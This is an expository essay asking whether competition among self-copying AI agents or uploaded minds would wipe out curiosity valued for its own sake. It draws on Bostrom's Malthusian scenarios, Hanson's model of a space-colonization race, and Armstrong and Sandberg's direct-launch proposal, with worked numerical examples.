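# Whether competition among expanding AI agents would eliminate curiosity valued for its own sake

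## The question and the ideas it rests on

Agents that compete for resources can use them for growth or for other things they value. Philosophers and economists who study the long-run future of AI ask what happens to those other things when the agents that grow fastest become the most numerous. Curiosity is a useful test case because satisfying it sometimes returns the resources it uses, but not always.

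Two AI agents of equal ability might each build probes that fly to other planets, gather material there and build more probes. One agent, the expander, puts everything it gathers into new probes. The other, the surveyor, spends 5% of its resources studying planets that will never help it expand. If each round of building doubles whatever an agent puts into it, the expander's probes multiply by 2 each round and the surveyor's by 1.9. Starting with one probe each, the expander has 1,024 after ten rounds and the surveyor about 613. After fifty rounds the surveyor owns roughly 7% of all the probes, and after a hundred about 0.6%.

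Nobody has attacked the surveyor, and its own stock has grown in every round. Whether its curiosity has survived depends on what "survived" means and on what happens when the planets run out.

### Three things that could survive

Someone who predicts that curiosity will survive might mean only that exploration continues, with probes still surveying planets and running experiments. They might instead mean that some agents still want to find things out for its own sake, or that someone consciously enjoys the discoveries. Any one of these could happen without the other two.

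The gap between exploring and wanting to explore comes from an older distinction between means and ends. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* through the case of a person whose sister has pneumonia. This person wants to give her penicillin and wants her to live, and English uses the same verb for both. But if penicillin turned out to be poison, the wish to give it would vanish at once, while the wish that she live would stay. In Yudkowsky's formal version, a number called utility attaches only to outcomes. An action $A$ gets an expected utility, which adds up the utility of each outcome $O$ weighted by how probable the action makes it:

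$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O \mid A)$$

Suppose the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. If she has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin itself has no utility in this calculation.

An agent has terminal curiosity when its utility function gives weight to learning itself. It engages in instrumental exploration when it gathers information only as far as it expects the information to serve some other goal. Suppose a survey uses the resources needed for one probe and has a one in ten chance of revealing ore worth twenty probes. The expander will do the survey, since the expected return is two probes. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected return falls to a fifth of a probe and the expander flies past, but the surveyor may still stop because it also values what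 it would learn.

People seem to have both kinds of motive. Grimm (2008) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who traces our interest in information to "curiosity and practical concerns". Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Curiosity or savouring?* illustrates instrumental curiosity with checking the stock market before investing, and non-instrumental curiosity with scrolling through Instagram with no purpose. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* describes experiments in which participants gave up money, exerted themselves physically or endured pain to learn the result of each lottery immediately. The lotteries were independent of one another, like coin flips, so knowing a result could not improve later winnings. Some participants may have wanted relief from uncertainty rather than knowledge for its own sake, so the experiments do not cleanly isolate terminal curiosity. They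 do show that a mind can make sacrifices for information with no practical use, as the surveyor does.

An agent can also explore without any such motive. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a capable AI would have to notice surprises and look for explanations, but need not value curiosity as an end. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the alternative by its usual name, a value-of-information calculation. The expander makes this kind of calculation about its ore. Engineers already build agents with goals of this kind. In the standard set-up that *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes for agents based on language models, completing the task earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so exploring counts only as a step towards the task.

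Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers agents who keep their old inclinations but must permanently suppress them to stay competitive. An AI in that position would still want to explore for its own sake but would never do it.

An agent can strongly want information without enjoying it. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* gives the example of a person who has just bought a house and keeps checking the prices of others nearby, although such comparisons tend to bring regret. A machine might even treat knowledge as one of its ends without having any experiences at all. Conversely, an agent could enjoy a catalogue of planets that others compiled long ago without wanting to add to it. An appreciator is an agent that consciously enjoys or values what it finds, rather than merely processing it.

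Bostrom is mainly concerned with this last kind of survival. He uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those that remain conscious and keep pursuits they enjoy for their own sake. His list of such pursuits includes scientific discovery, along with humour, love, art and sport. He describes a possible society of great wealth and intricate technology that contains no being whose welfare matters, which he later likened to a Disneyland without children. Research might flourish in such a society without anyone enjoying it.

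### What selection needs

The surveyor's share shrinks through selection, which is the change in a population when inherited differences make some members grow or copy themselves faster than others. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how fast they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that differ. Inheritance can work through genes, culture or anything else that produces this resemblance.

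Shortage is not on the list. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, provided that they divide at different speeds. He also gives a formula for the pace. If the better type has an advantage of $m$ to 1 in each generation, the frequency of a rare inferior type falls as

$$p_t = p_0\,m^{-t}$$

One type of evening-primrose pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another, so the weaker type becomes ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations. The expander's advantage is 2 to 1.9, or about 1.05 to 1, so the same tenfold fall takes about 45 rounds of copying, which is slow only if the rounds are long.

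In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) found that many textbook versions of these conditions handle time incorrectly. He imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, so the two types appear equally fit if fitness is measured by counting offspring. Yet the fast type multiplies by 2 each day and the slow type by the square root of 2, so after ten days a single fast founder has 1,024 descendants and a slow one has 32. Curiosity would therefore put the surveyor at a disadvantage even if it only delayed its copies and did not reduce their number. Godfrey-Smith also notes that a trait can spread even if fitness itself is not heritable, as long as the trait is. The surveyor's copies therefore have to inherit its habit of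 spending 5% on study, but not its fitness.

A type's fitness, meaning how fast it multiplies or gains resources relative to its rivals, always depends on its environment. Lewontin reports an experiment on RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. With a chemical present that hinders copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. The surveyor's handicap also depends on its environment. It exists because the example stipulates that the planets the surveyor studies are useless, and it could disappear if enough of them had something useful on them.

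Digital agents could meet the three conditions much faster than animals do. Bostrom observes that an AI, or a human mind running on a computer, could reproduce almost instantly, and that its copies would need no upbringing because they would start with everything the original knew. He thinks such a population could double in days or less. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) add in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the speed of growth would depend on the supply of hardware, and that changes which take a human population centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. An owner who deletes an outdated mind can also run the newest edition on the same machine at once, whereas a human replacement takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up.

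Exact copying makes inheritance nearly perfect, but it removes the random errors that supply biological evolution with new variants. Bostrom grants that error-correcting codes could make accidental mutation negligible. He doubts that this would stop new variants from appearing, since agents would still learn, add new abilities and combine parts of different minds, with results that are hard to foresee. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* adds that people would deliberately alter digital minds to suit particular jobs. Selection can also have a large effect without new variants, because the expander and the surveyor differ from the start and perfect copying preserves the difference. These arguments don't settle how far today's AI systems satisfy the conditions, which is a question of fact.

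### Full worlds and common rules

Growth like the probes' cannot continue forever. A population reaches the Malthusian limit when it has grown until its members have only what they need to keep going. The limit is named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that higher wages would let workers raise more children, whose competition for work would push wages down again. The last two centuries did not follow this pattern, which Bostrom (2009) explains by the economy growing faster than the population. He reports that world population was growing by just over 1% a year, while the world economy had grown by about 3% a year over three decades.

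Bostrom regards this gap as temporary. It exists because people have fewer children than they could support and because children take a long time to mature, and neither limit need apply to software. Shulman and Bostrom argue that firms in a free market would probably keep making digital minds until the wages of the last one only just covered its cost, and that as natural resources became scarce, wages would fall towards the cost of keeping a machine running.

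Expansion into space would postpone the limit without removing it. Bostrom notes that even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, while a population can grow exponentially. A sphere a thousand light years across would need at least five hundred years to double its radius and so hold eight times as much, while a population that doubles annually becomes eight times larger in three years.

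While resources are plentiful, the surveyor's studies slow its growth. At the Malthusian limit there is no surplus, so the 5% it devotes to them has to come out of its upkeep.

The pressure on the surveyor also depends on whether anyone can make rules for everybody. In a multipolar world, many independent agents compete and none can make such rules. The opposite case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and even a moral code so widely shared that its followers enforce it on everyone else, so a singleton need not be one ruler or one machine. It may also contain many different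 agents with conflicting goals. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

A rule that every builder must set aside 5% of its resources would slow the expander to 1.9 and end its advantage. A singleton could enforce that rule, although it could just as well forbid the surveys. In a multipolar world the expander can refuse to follow it, and the result may be something hardly anyone wanted. Assadi suggests that farming spread in this way. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, and over thousands of years the larger groups won the territory.

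### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". The eudaemonic agents may lose their resources to more efficient rivals until they die out. Or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

The example of a region with a million planets and room for one probe on each shows how the two are connected. The expander alone would fill the region in 20 rounds, and the surveyor alone in 22. If they start together, the region fills up during the twentieth round, with the surveyor on about 27% of the planets. If each side can then keep the planets it holds, the surveyor's share stops falling and the surveyor never dies out. If both go on copying and contest occupied planets, and the expander keeps its 5% edge, the surveyor loses planets every round and has none left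 after about 250 more rounds. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property from such rivals in the long run.

Bostrom counts the outcome as a disaster even if they could, because of what they would have done with the rest. In the example, the surveyor loses nearly three quarters of the planets, all of which it would have reached on its own two rounds later. Someone who wants only that curiosity exist somewhere can be content with 27%, or with a single planet. Bostrom measures the total resources controlled by eudaemonic agents, and he treats keeping that total above zero as only a minimum goal.

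He adds that, by that measure, rivals who shrink the eudaemonic share could still do good on balance if they enlarged the total, and he suggests that property-owning robots without feelings might do so. If the economy became a hundred times richer, a surveyor that owned a tenth of it would have ten times what it had when it owned everything. The expander in the example does not enlarge the total in this way, since it only reaches planets a little sooner than the surveyor would have.

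## The argument that competition removes whatever does not pay

Bostrom argued in 2004 that competition could eliminate eudaemonic agents, and returned to the argument in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He asks what could go wrong while minds and societies keep growing more complex, setting aside wars, plagues and other sudden disasters, as well as futures in which life becomes simpler.

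### From copying to outsourcing

Bostrom's main example starts with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Some people upload themselves and make so many copies that incomes fall to the Malthusian limit. If a welfare programme promised every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy freely, Bostrom expects that it would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Suppose the economy became a hundred times larger in a year while the population doubled every week. After 52 weeks there would be about 4.5 quadrillion uploads for each one at the start, and income per head would have fallen by a factor of 45 trillion. In practice, copying would stop long before then, when a new copy could not pay for the hardware it ran on.

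Once incomes are this low, small savings matter. Bostrom imagines that engineers learn to split a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and connect them with modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earn more, so standards spread. Uploads begin to buy abilities they used to have, reasoning that they don't need to know arithmetic when they can buy time from a firm that specializes in it. Eventually they hire executive modules, which read an upload's goals and run its affairs.

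Some uploads would rather do these things for themselves. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans, and he expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them over time. Each hobby may reduce productivity only slightly, but if each makes an upload 1% less productive, ten make it nearly 10% less productive. A rival that has no hobbies and doubles every round has 1,024 copies after ten rounds, while the hobbyist has about 375.

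Competition could remove curiosity in the same way. An upload that used to wonder about distant planets could hire a survey firm that sends a probe only when the likely finds would repay the cost. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that evolution may have given people their taste for steady novelty to make them explore. He adds that the taste has since become an end in itself and is not the most efficient way of exploring. If a calculation can find useful information with fewer resources, an upload that keeps the taste would be at the same disadvantage as one that keeps any other hobby.

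This argument depends on separate modules being more efficient than whole minds, and Bostrom does not take that for granted. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, so the most efficient bundle could be about as large as a human mind. Bostrom points to the economics literature on a related question, why firms do some work themselves instead of buying it all from others. But he sees no compelling reason to expect a human-like bundle to be the most efficient. Human minds may be the best design only for biological brains, which cannot copy a module on demand or send large amounts of data to one another.

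### An empty society and a joyless one

In the scenario that Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", this process leaves no conscious beings. The society might contain single modules, vast colonies of modules, and minds of roughly human complexity with alien designs. He compares the colonies to corporations and states, which people generally assume feel nothing beyond what their members feel. He compares the single modules to a piece of brain removed to stop epilepsy, which nobody thinks the surgery harms. He thinks that conscious machines could matter as much as people do. *Superintelligence* presents this society, the "Disneyland with no children", as "an extreme case". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

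Bostrom's comparisons explain why most people would give the modules no moral weight, but they do not show that a colony of modules would have no experiences. In *Superintelligence*, he suggests another way experience could disappear. Pleasure and pain might not be the best way to motivate an artificial mind, and a more advanced design might use an explicit utility function instead. Even if machine intelligence began with conscious uploads, competition could reward designs less and less like a brain. Terminal curiosity could outlast consciousness in such a world, but no one would be left to appreciate anything.

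Competition might also preserve some traits, such as consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that superintelligent AI might not be conscious, because a mind that finds everything easy has no need for effortful conscious thought. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that this underplays competition, since an agent that has to compete with other superintelligences for resources will not find everything easy. If consciousness helps with hard problems, competition would be a reason to keep it.

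In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but have no time for anything that does not pay. Bostrom imagines endless repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Every pursuit he lists as enjoyed for its own sake could disappear, including philosophy and scientific discovery. Laboratories could still fit into this economy because science is useful, but they might study only what their owners would pay for.

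*Superintelligence* asks how such workers would feel. Most people today describe themselves as quite or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom considers this a poor guide, because the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could set an upload's mood to anything. In the free market he describes, owners would choose whichever mood was most productive, and he says nobody knows which that would be. If it were "joyful eagerness", the economy might be close to a paradise. But it might be sullen or anxious concentration, since happy workers may be more prone to "creative leaps and flights of fancy" that employers would not want in most jobs.

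Neither mood leaves much room for idle questions. A worker that delights in the data it processes is an appreciator, but it may never wonder about anything outside its job. Imaginative speculation would survive mainly where it helped agents compete, perhaps in research.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom disputes what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. This is the view that evolution, which has so far produced consciousness, language and science, can be expected to continue in the same direction. His first objection is that we would see a record of success whether or not success was likely. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before anyone there can think about evolution. Everyone who does think about it will live on one of the other planets and look back on an unbroken rise from simple replicators to intelligence.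 They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded, so they cannot use it to work out how likely success was.

The need for an observer does not explain all the progress that impresses people, because they could have wondered about evolution without the wealth and knowledge of the past few centuries. Bostrom separately argues that even a trend that was inevitable in the past may depend on conditions that will not last.

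One such condition is that human desires no longer fit the world people live in, which Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. Someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. If technology and society stayed the same long enough, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture could produce the same result faster. The Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman, and Bostrom notes in his 2009 essay that their population has kept growing even though many members leave. He concludes there that "Malthus would eventually be vindicated" if society stayed frozen.

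The 2004 paper also cites a study in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. This fits Bostrom's general point that what people now choose to do with their lives is often not what would leave the most descendants. The figure does not measure the effect of curiosity, though, because people go to university for many reasons.

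### Curiosity as a display

The disequilibrium cannot account for all of people's useless pursuits, because our Pleistocene ancestors already had many of them. Biologists explain some of these as costly signals, which are reliable because they are hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can grow and maintain an extravagant tail, so a peahen that prefers such tails gets a fit mate. Human displays can similarly prove wealth, intelligence or the quality of one's allies. Bostrom considers the hope that play, and even consciousness, might survive among advanced machines as signals of something valuable. He finds this hard to rule out but gives three reasons to doubt it.

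One reason is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. This is a weak reason to expect curiosity to disappear, because exploration can impress allies and rivals as well as mates. A passage that Bostrom quotes counts among such displays the prestige contests in which nations "even land people on the Moon". Schwitzgebel does not rule out sexual selection among superintelligences, and thinks it might favour great artistic taste. But a contest for prestige keeps exploration going only while it impresses someone. A nation that went to the Moon to impress its rivals has no reason to go back once they lose interest, unless it also wants something there.

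Bostrom also thinks that advanced agents could prove their qualities with fewer resources. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches, and an auditing firm might one day inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. Lying would still take a lot of resources, but an honest agent would need very few. Suppose the surveyor's useless studies had justified their 5% by convincing customers that it was intelligent. If an audit convinces the same customers for 0.1%, an agent that switches to audits multiplies by 1.998 each round instead of 1.9. Copying reduces the work of auditing further, because a firm that has tested one upload only has to check that the others are identical to it.

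Audits lose this advantage if nobody can read an agent's abilities from its code. An auditor would then have to test the agent on problems it could not have seen before, and a record of original discoveries would be good evidence of ability. But customers would reward discoveries that they could check and that looked difficult, and these need not be the ones the agent was curious about.

The remaining reason is that the surviving displays may not be worth having. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying great amounts of wealth. Bostrom asks whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Discovery is more useful than most displays, because other agents can use what an explorer learns long after the contest is over. Even so, a surveying contest could also become wasteful, with rivals filling archives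 with measurements that nobody reads just to show that they have resources to spare.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Bostrom says we have no strong reason for or against thinking that competition leads to either scenario by default, and he wants to replace confidence in progress with agnosticism. He doubts that eudaemonic agents would necessarily die out in an open war over resources. Unlike plants and animals, they could form alliances, and advanced technology might let them make permanent commitments, so some of them might end up safe on the winning side. He argues more firmly that if the default is bad, a free market would not protect eudaemonic agents enough, and only a singleton could.

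Scott Alexander was less cautious. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, he argued that Malthusian competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other "necessarily results in paring away" everything that is not as productive as possible. He thought such a world was less likely than a singleton. His essay *Meditations on Moloch*, from the same month, extended the argument far beyond digital minds. He uses the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it would prefer a different one.

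One of Alexander's examples is an island where rats have so much food that they can spend their time on art. Once there are as many rats as the island can feed, a sect gives up art to look for food and loses slightly fewer members each generation than the others do. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and families who need two incomes to buy a house near a good school. Someone gives up a shared value to get ahead, the others have to follow or lose, and everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, without the value.

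In Alexander's version, competitors can imitate whoever is winning, so the argument does not depend on replication or inheritance. It therefore applies to people whose job is to find things out. He argues that a scientist who alone adopts stricter statistical methods will get fewer striking results, so no one has an incentive to go first, even if all scientists would like the whole field to change.

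How much competition removes depends on how intense it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that Alexander himself separates ten cases of perfect competition, which is supposed to destroy all value, from four cases of imperfect competition. Under perfect competition, no firm has profit to spare. A firm with a patent or an unusually good site does, and its owner could spend it on curiosity. Alexander expected such advantages to be temporary, because an agent would use them up or rivals would copy them.

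Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* bases a similar warning on an experiment. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA into a dish with the raw materials for copying it, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything except reproduce, and the fastest-copying strands took over. After 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala believes technology will similarly loosen the constraints that make human values useful, and expects humanity to vanish eventually. The comparison applies to curiosity only if a mind can get everything it needs without exploring, as the RNA could in its dish.

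In his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well and no longer need to work, and he asks what the point of their lives would then be. This premise sets aside the earlier danger without refuting it. Schwitzgebel thinks the book underplays how much competition would remain. A single lineage of self-copying AI could restart the competition, and even agents with no interest in copying themselves would have to compete with it for resources. Shortages would be most obvious to those who stayed near the crowded place where its expansion began.

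## The argument from the race to colonize space

An agent that left the crowd could look for planets and stars that nobody owned. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that competition would continue there and would determine what kind of colonist led the expansion. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis had proposed that only civilizations that gave up material growth for "non-material goals" would survive, and that they would fill the galaxy. Hanson instead built an economic model in which colonists may start with many different goals, and asked whose descendants would end up at the front.

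### Seeds, stars and first arrival

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which builds and launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in uncolonized oases, because it is hard to see how anyone could police seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. These oases are therefore a cosmic commons, meaning resources that nobody owns yet and that go to whoever arrives first.

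Hanson measures a colony's reproduction by a number $G$, the seeds it can expect to deliver safely to the next region:

$$G = \frac{R(T - x/v)}{C \cdot A}$$

Here $x$ is the distance a seed flies and $v$ is its speed, so the flight lasts $x/v$. $T$ is the time from one landing to the next, which leaves $T - x/v$ for growing at the oasis. $R$ is the amount of resources the colony has left for seeds after growing for that long and building a launching facility. $C$ is the amount of resources needed to make each seed, which depends on the seed's speed and toughness. $A$ is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight on average, and it rises with distance.

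Suppose a colony waits until it can build 1,000 seeds and one in 50 survives, so that $G$ is 20. Its descendants multiply quickly, but they cannot stay in front. A rival that leaves as soon as it can build 100 seeds still has two survivors, and they land earlier. Hanson's point is that any line with $G$ above 1 has slack that a rival could turn into speed, either by launching sooner or by flying farther. At the leading edge, the outermost part of the wave of colonization, selection therefore favours whichever strategy solves

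$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1$$

The fastest strategy normally uses up all the slack, which leaves $G$ at exactly 1. This means that, on average, one seed from each colony survives to found another, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion. Colonies at the frontier therefore have nothing to spare, as in the Malthusian limit, even though they are surrounded by unclaimed stars.

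### What a small diversion does

Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect on curiosity. Suppose every frontier colony can build 1,000 seeds, each with a one in 1,000 chance of surviving, so that a colony replaces itself on average. Surveyor colonies spend 1% of their resources on studying their star for its own sake, so each launches only 990 seeds and leaves an average of 0.99 successors. If a million surveyor colonies start at the edge, about 366,000 remain after 100 generations and about 43 after 1,000. Unlike the surveyor in the opening example, which kept multiplying while its share shrank, these surveyors eventually disappear from the edge.

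The calculation assumes that both kinds of colony wait equally long, build equally good seeds and send them equally far, that every successor inherits its founder's habits, and that the studies never turn up anything useful. The surveyors could instead wait until they had made up the missing 1%. If their resources were still growing by 5% a year, each delay would last about ten weeks, or 200 years in total over 1,000 generations. If each generation lasted a century, the surveyors would be only 0.2% slower than the expanders, but expanders would already occupy the best oases by the time the surveyors arrived.

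Colonies that divert only one part in 10,000 last much longer, keeping about 90% of their number after 1,000 generations. The number of generations therefore matters as much as the size of the diversion, and that number depends on how far seeds can fly. Crossing 100,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy, takes 1,000 generations if each hop covers 100 light years, but only 100 generations if each covers 1,000.

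### Life at the frontier

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes what life might be like near the edge of space colonization a million years from now. Colonists there would have few luxuries, since they would put nearly everything into growing or flying faster. Hanson says some settled descendants of ours might isolate planets of primitive life to study their evolution, or build gigantic brains to calculate more digits of pi, but he does not expect this of colonists shaped by a long race.

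Exploration that helps a colony compete would do much better. Colonies might build observatories and simulators to choose where their seeds should land. In the 1998 model, a seed gets only one attempt at landing, and Hanson shows that colonists would put more resources into identifying free oases as these became scarcer. Research could help even more. If the risk per light year is constant and a colony has to launch a trillion seeds for one to survive, an innovation that halves that risk reduces the number of seeds needed to a million.

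The model leaves little room for such innovations because it holds technology fixed. The later chapter assumes that technology hardly improves after a million years of searching. If so, frontier colonies might watch the sky closely, but mainly to find landing sites and avoid hazards.

This argument does not settle whether the colonists would be appreciators. Hanson says it is hard to foresee what kinds of minds they would have, but he thinks they "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives", because a hard, competitive life would seem normal to them. That is his judgement and not a result of the model, whose results would be the same if the colonists felt nothing.

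He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, but he does not claim that this future is likely. He presents the scenario as a description, not a warning or a recommendation.

### Who fills the space behind

The edge of the colonization wave is thin, and nearly all the colonized volume eventually lies far behind it. In the 1998 paper, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the wave. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. It uses up the resources that support fast growth and leaves others unused, perhaps including most starlight.

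The 2008 chapter also describes how this empty region could fill up. A line can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few settlers at oases far behind the front, since their resources could do little for the race there. Those settlers could develop their oasis and then send seeds to deserted ones nearby. If they started with one ten-thousandth of what the original colony had, they would match it after about 14 doublings, provided the oasis could still support that much growth.

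Hanson concludes that selection works only weakly against leaving settlers behind. He also thinks the first colonists at an oasis could repel invaders indefinitely. So for a long time the interior would belong to whatever kinds of settlers the frontier colonists happened to leave there. He calls these settlers' strategies "somewhat arbitrary", since they would depend on details of how colonists' behaviour is encoded and varies.

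The model is most favourable to terminal curiosity among colonists that have given up the race, because one that began to study things only then would hardly slow its line down. But the race does not favour that habit over any other way of settling. Curiosity would have to pass unused through many frontier generations, or arise again among the settlers. It might then face more competition, because colonists who settle earlier can claim more of the deserted oases around them. Hanson accepts that local selection might eventually favour some settlers over others, but he does not try to work out which.

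Curious colonists might also arrive later, in a slower wave. The 1998 paper allows for a second wave of colonists who have quite different preferences and live on whatever grew too slowly to interest the first colonists. A wave that starts from the same place and moves at 79% of the first wave's speed will have covered about half as much space at any given time. That could leave a lot of room for slower ways of life. But the slower wave would have its own leading edge, where colonists would face the same pressure to use up all slack.

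Settlers of either kind are safe only if conquerors would lose more than they gained. Hanson assumes they would, because sending seeds takes a lot of resources and even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself. In *Space races*, the researcher Anders Sandberg (2018) adds that a civilization able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, so the invader would lose whatever it had used in the attack. This threat would not deter an invader that wanted something other than resources. Hanson also grants that weapons able to destroy an oasis from far away might be within an attacker's means. If conquerors did gain more than they lost, expanders could keep taking oases from curious settlers long after the race had moved on.

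### Hop by hop or straight there

Hanson says his approach needs enough generations of colonization, enough variety in colonists' personalities, and enough stability for descendants to resemble their ancestors. Digital copying could supply the stability. Variety depends on politics, because if a strong central government kept every colonist to one standard personality for a million years, that personality would determine how fast colonization went. A government could enforce such a standard while the region around Earth was still growing and innovating, since richer and more advanced pursuers could overtake any rebels. Once progress there slowed, colonists who left fast enough would be out of reach. Hanson thinks that, given enough generations, one or two lines of colonists determined to win would be enough to start the process he describes.

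It is less clear that there would be so many generations. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to skip nearly all of them. Machines on Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to launch material for more collectors, which would power further mining. On the paper's assumptions, they would take the planet apart in about 31 years and surround the Sun with collectors. Fixed launchers would then fire probes straight at other galaxies, each carrying a 30-gram self-copying machine and the fuel to stop it. A fusion-powered probe travelling at 80% of light speed would weigh about 15 tonnes at launch. Sending two to each of the several hundred million galaxies within reach at that speed would take six hours of the collectors' output. If each self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes, it would take 11,400 years of output.

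Each replicator would build its own collectors on arrival and launch probes at the surrounding stars. At the extreme, no colony would be more than two steps from the original civilization. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in response to Hanson that with so few generations, colonists have little opportunity to evolve towards reckless expansion, and the founders can more easily keep control of their probes' goals. In the example of the surveyors who divert 1%, 98% of them would remain after two steps.

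Much of this dispute is about engineering. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can travel a million light years both quickly and reliably, and that stopping often is the fastest way to go far because losses mount with distance. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that flying farther mostly just takes longer. They calculate that about 31 probes would be enough for one to reach even the most distant target at 99% of light speed. But the number grows exponentially with the amount of dangerous dust on the way, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

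A few stops might be useful even if long flights are safe. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. Stopping that often would still involve far fewer generations than travelling from star to star.

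Direct launch removes most of the slow selection between generations, but groups can still compete in a single step. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can take everything by sending the same probes to the same places slightly faster. If an expander launches a probe at 80% of light speed and a surveyor puts 5% less energy into an identical one, the surveyor's probe travels at about 79.1% of light speed and reaches a galaxy a million light years away roughly 15,000 years after the expander's.

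The surveyor would do better to keep the same speed and launch later. If the whole project needs six hours of power, diverting 5% to study delays it by 19 minutes. Small accidents on the way would probably affect which probe arrived first more than that delay would. The surveyor could also stop studying for six hours, much as the researcher Carl Shulman suggests that patient agents could race first and pursue their other goals afterwards. Curiosity is this small a disadvantage only if six hours of power is enough to compete, and a rival could keep using more power to gain speed.

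### What extra speed costs

The energy needed to accelerate a probe of mass $m$ to speed $v$ is

$$E = (\gamma - 1)mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The table applies this to a journey of 100,000 light years. It gives the energy as a multiple of $mc^2$, the energy that would come from converting the whole probe, and leaves out fuel for stopping.

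| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy, as a multiple of $mc^2$ | Journey time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 200,000 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 125,000 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 101,010 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 100,100 |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 100,010 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes three and a half times the energy and saves about 900 years. Going on to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves only 90. An agent that only wanted to reach the stars reasonably soon would stop well before this. In a race, though, arriving 90 years earlier is a comfortable win, so a rival that has the energy has a reason to use it.

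A group can sometimes win the race by delaying its launch. Sandberg imagines a group that uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light years away in 240 years. A competitor with the other 20% would need 361 years if it set out directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. To win, it must gather for between seven and 40 years. The richer group could also gather resources first.

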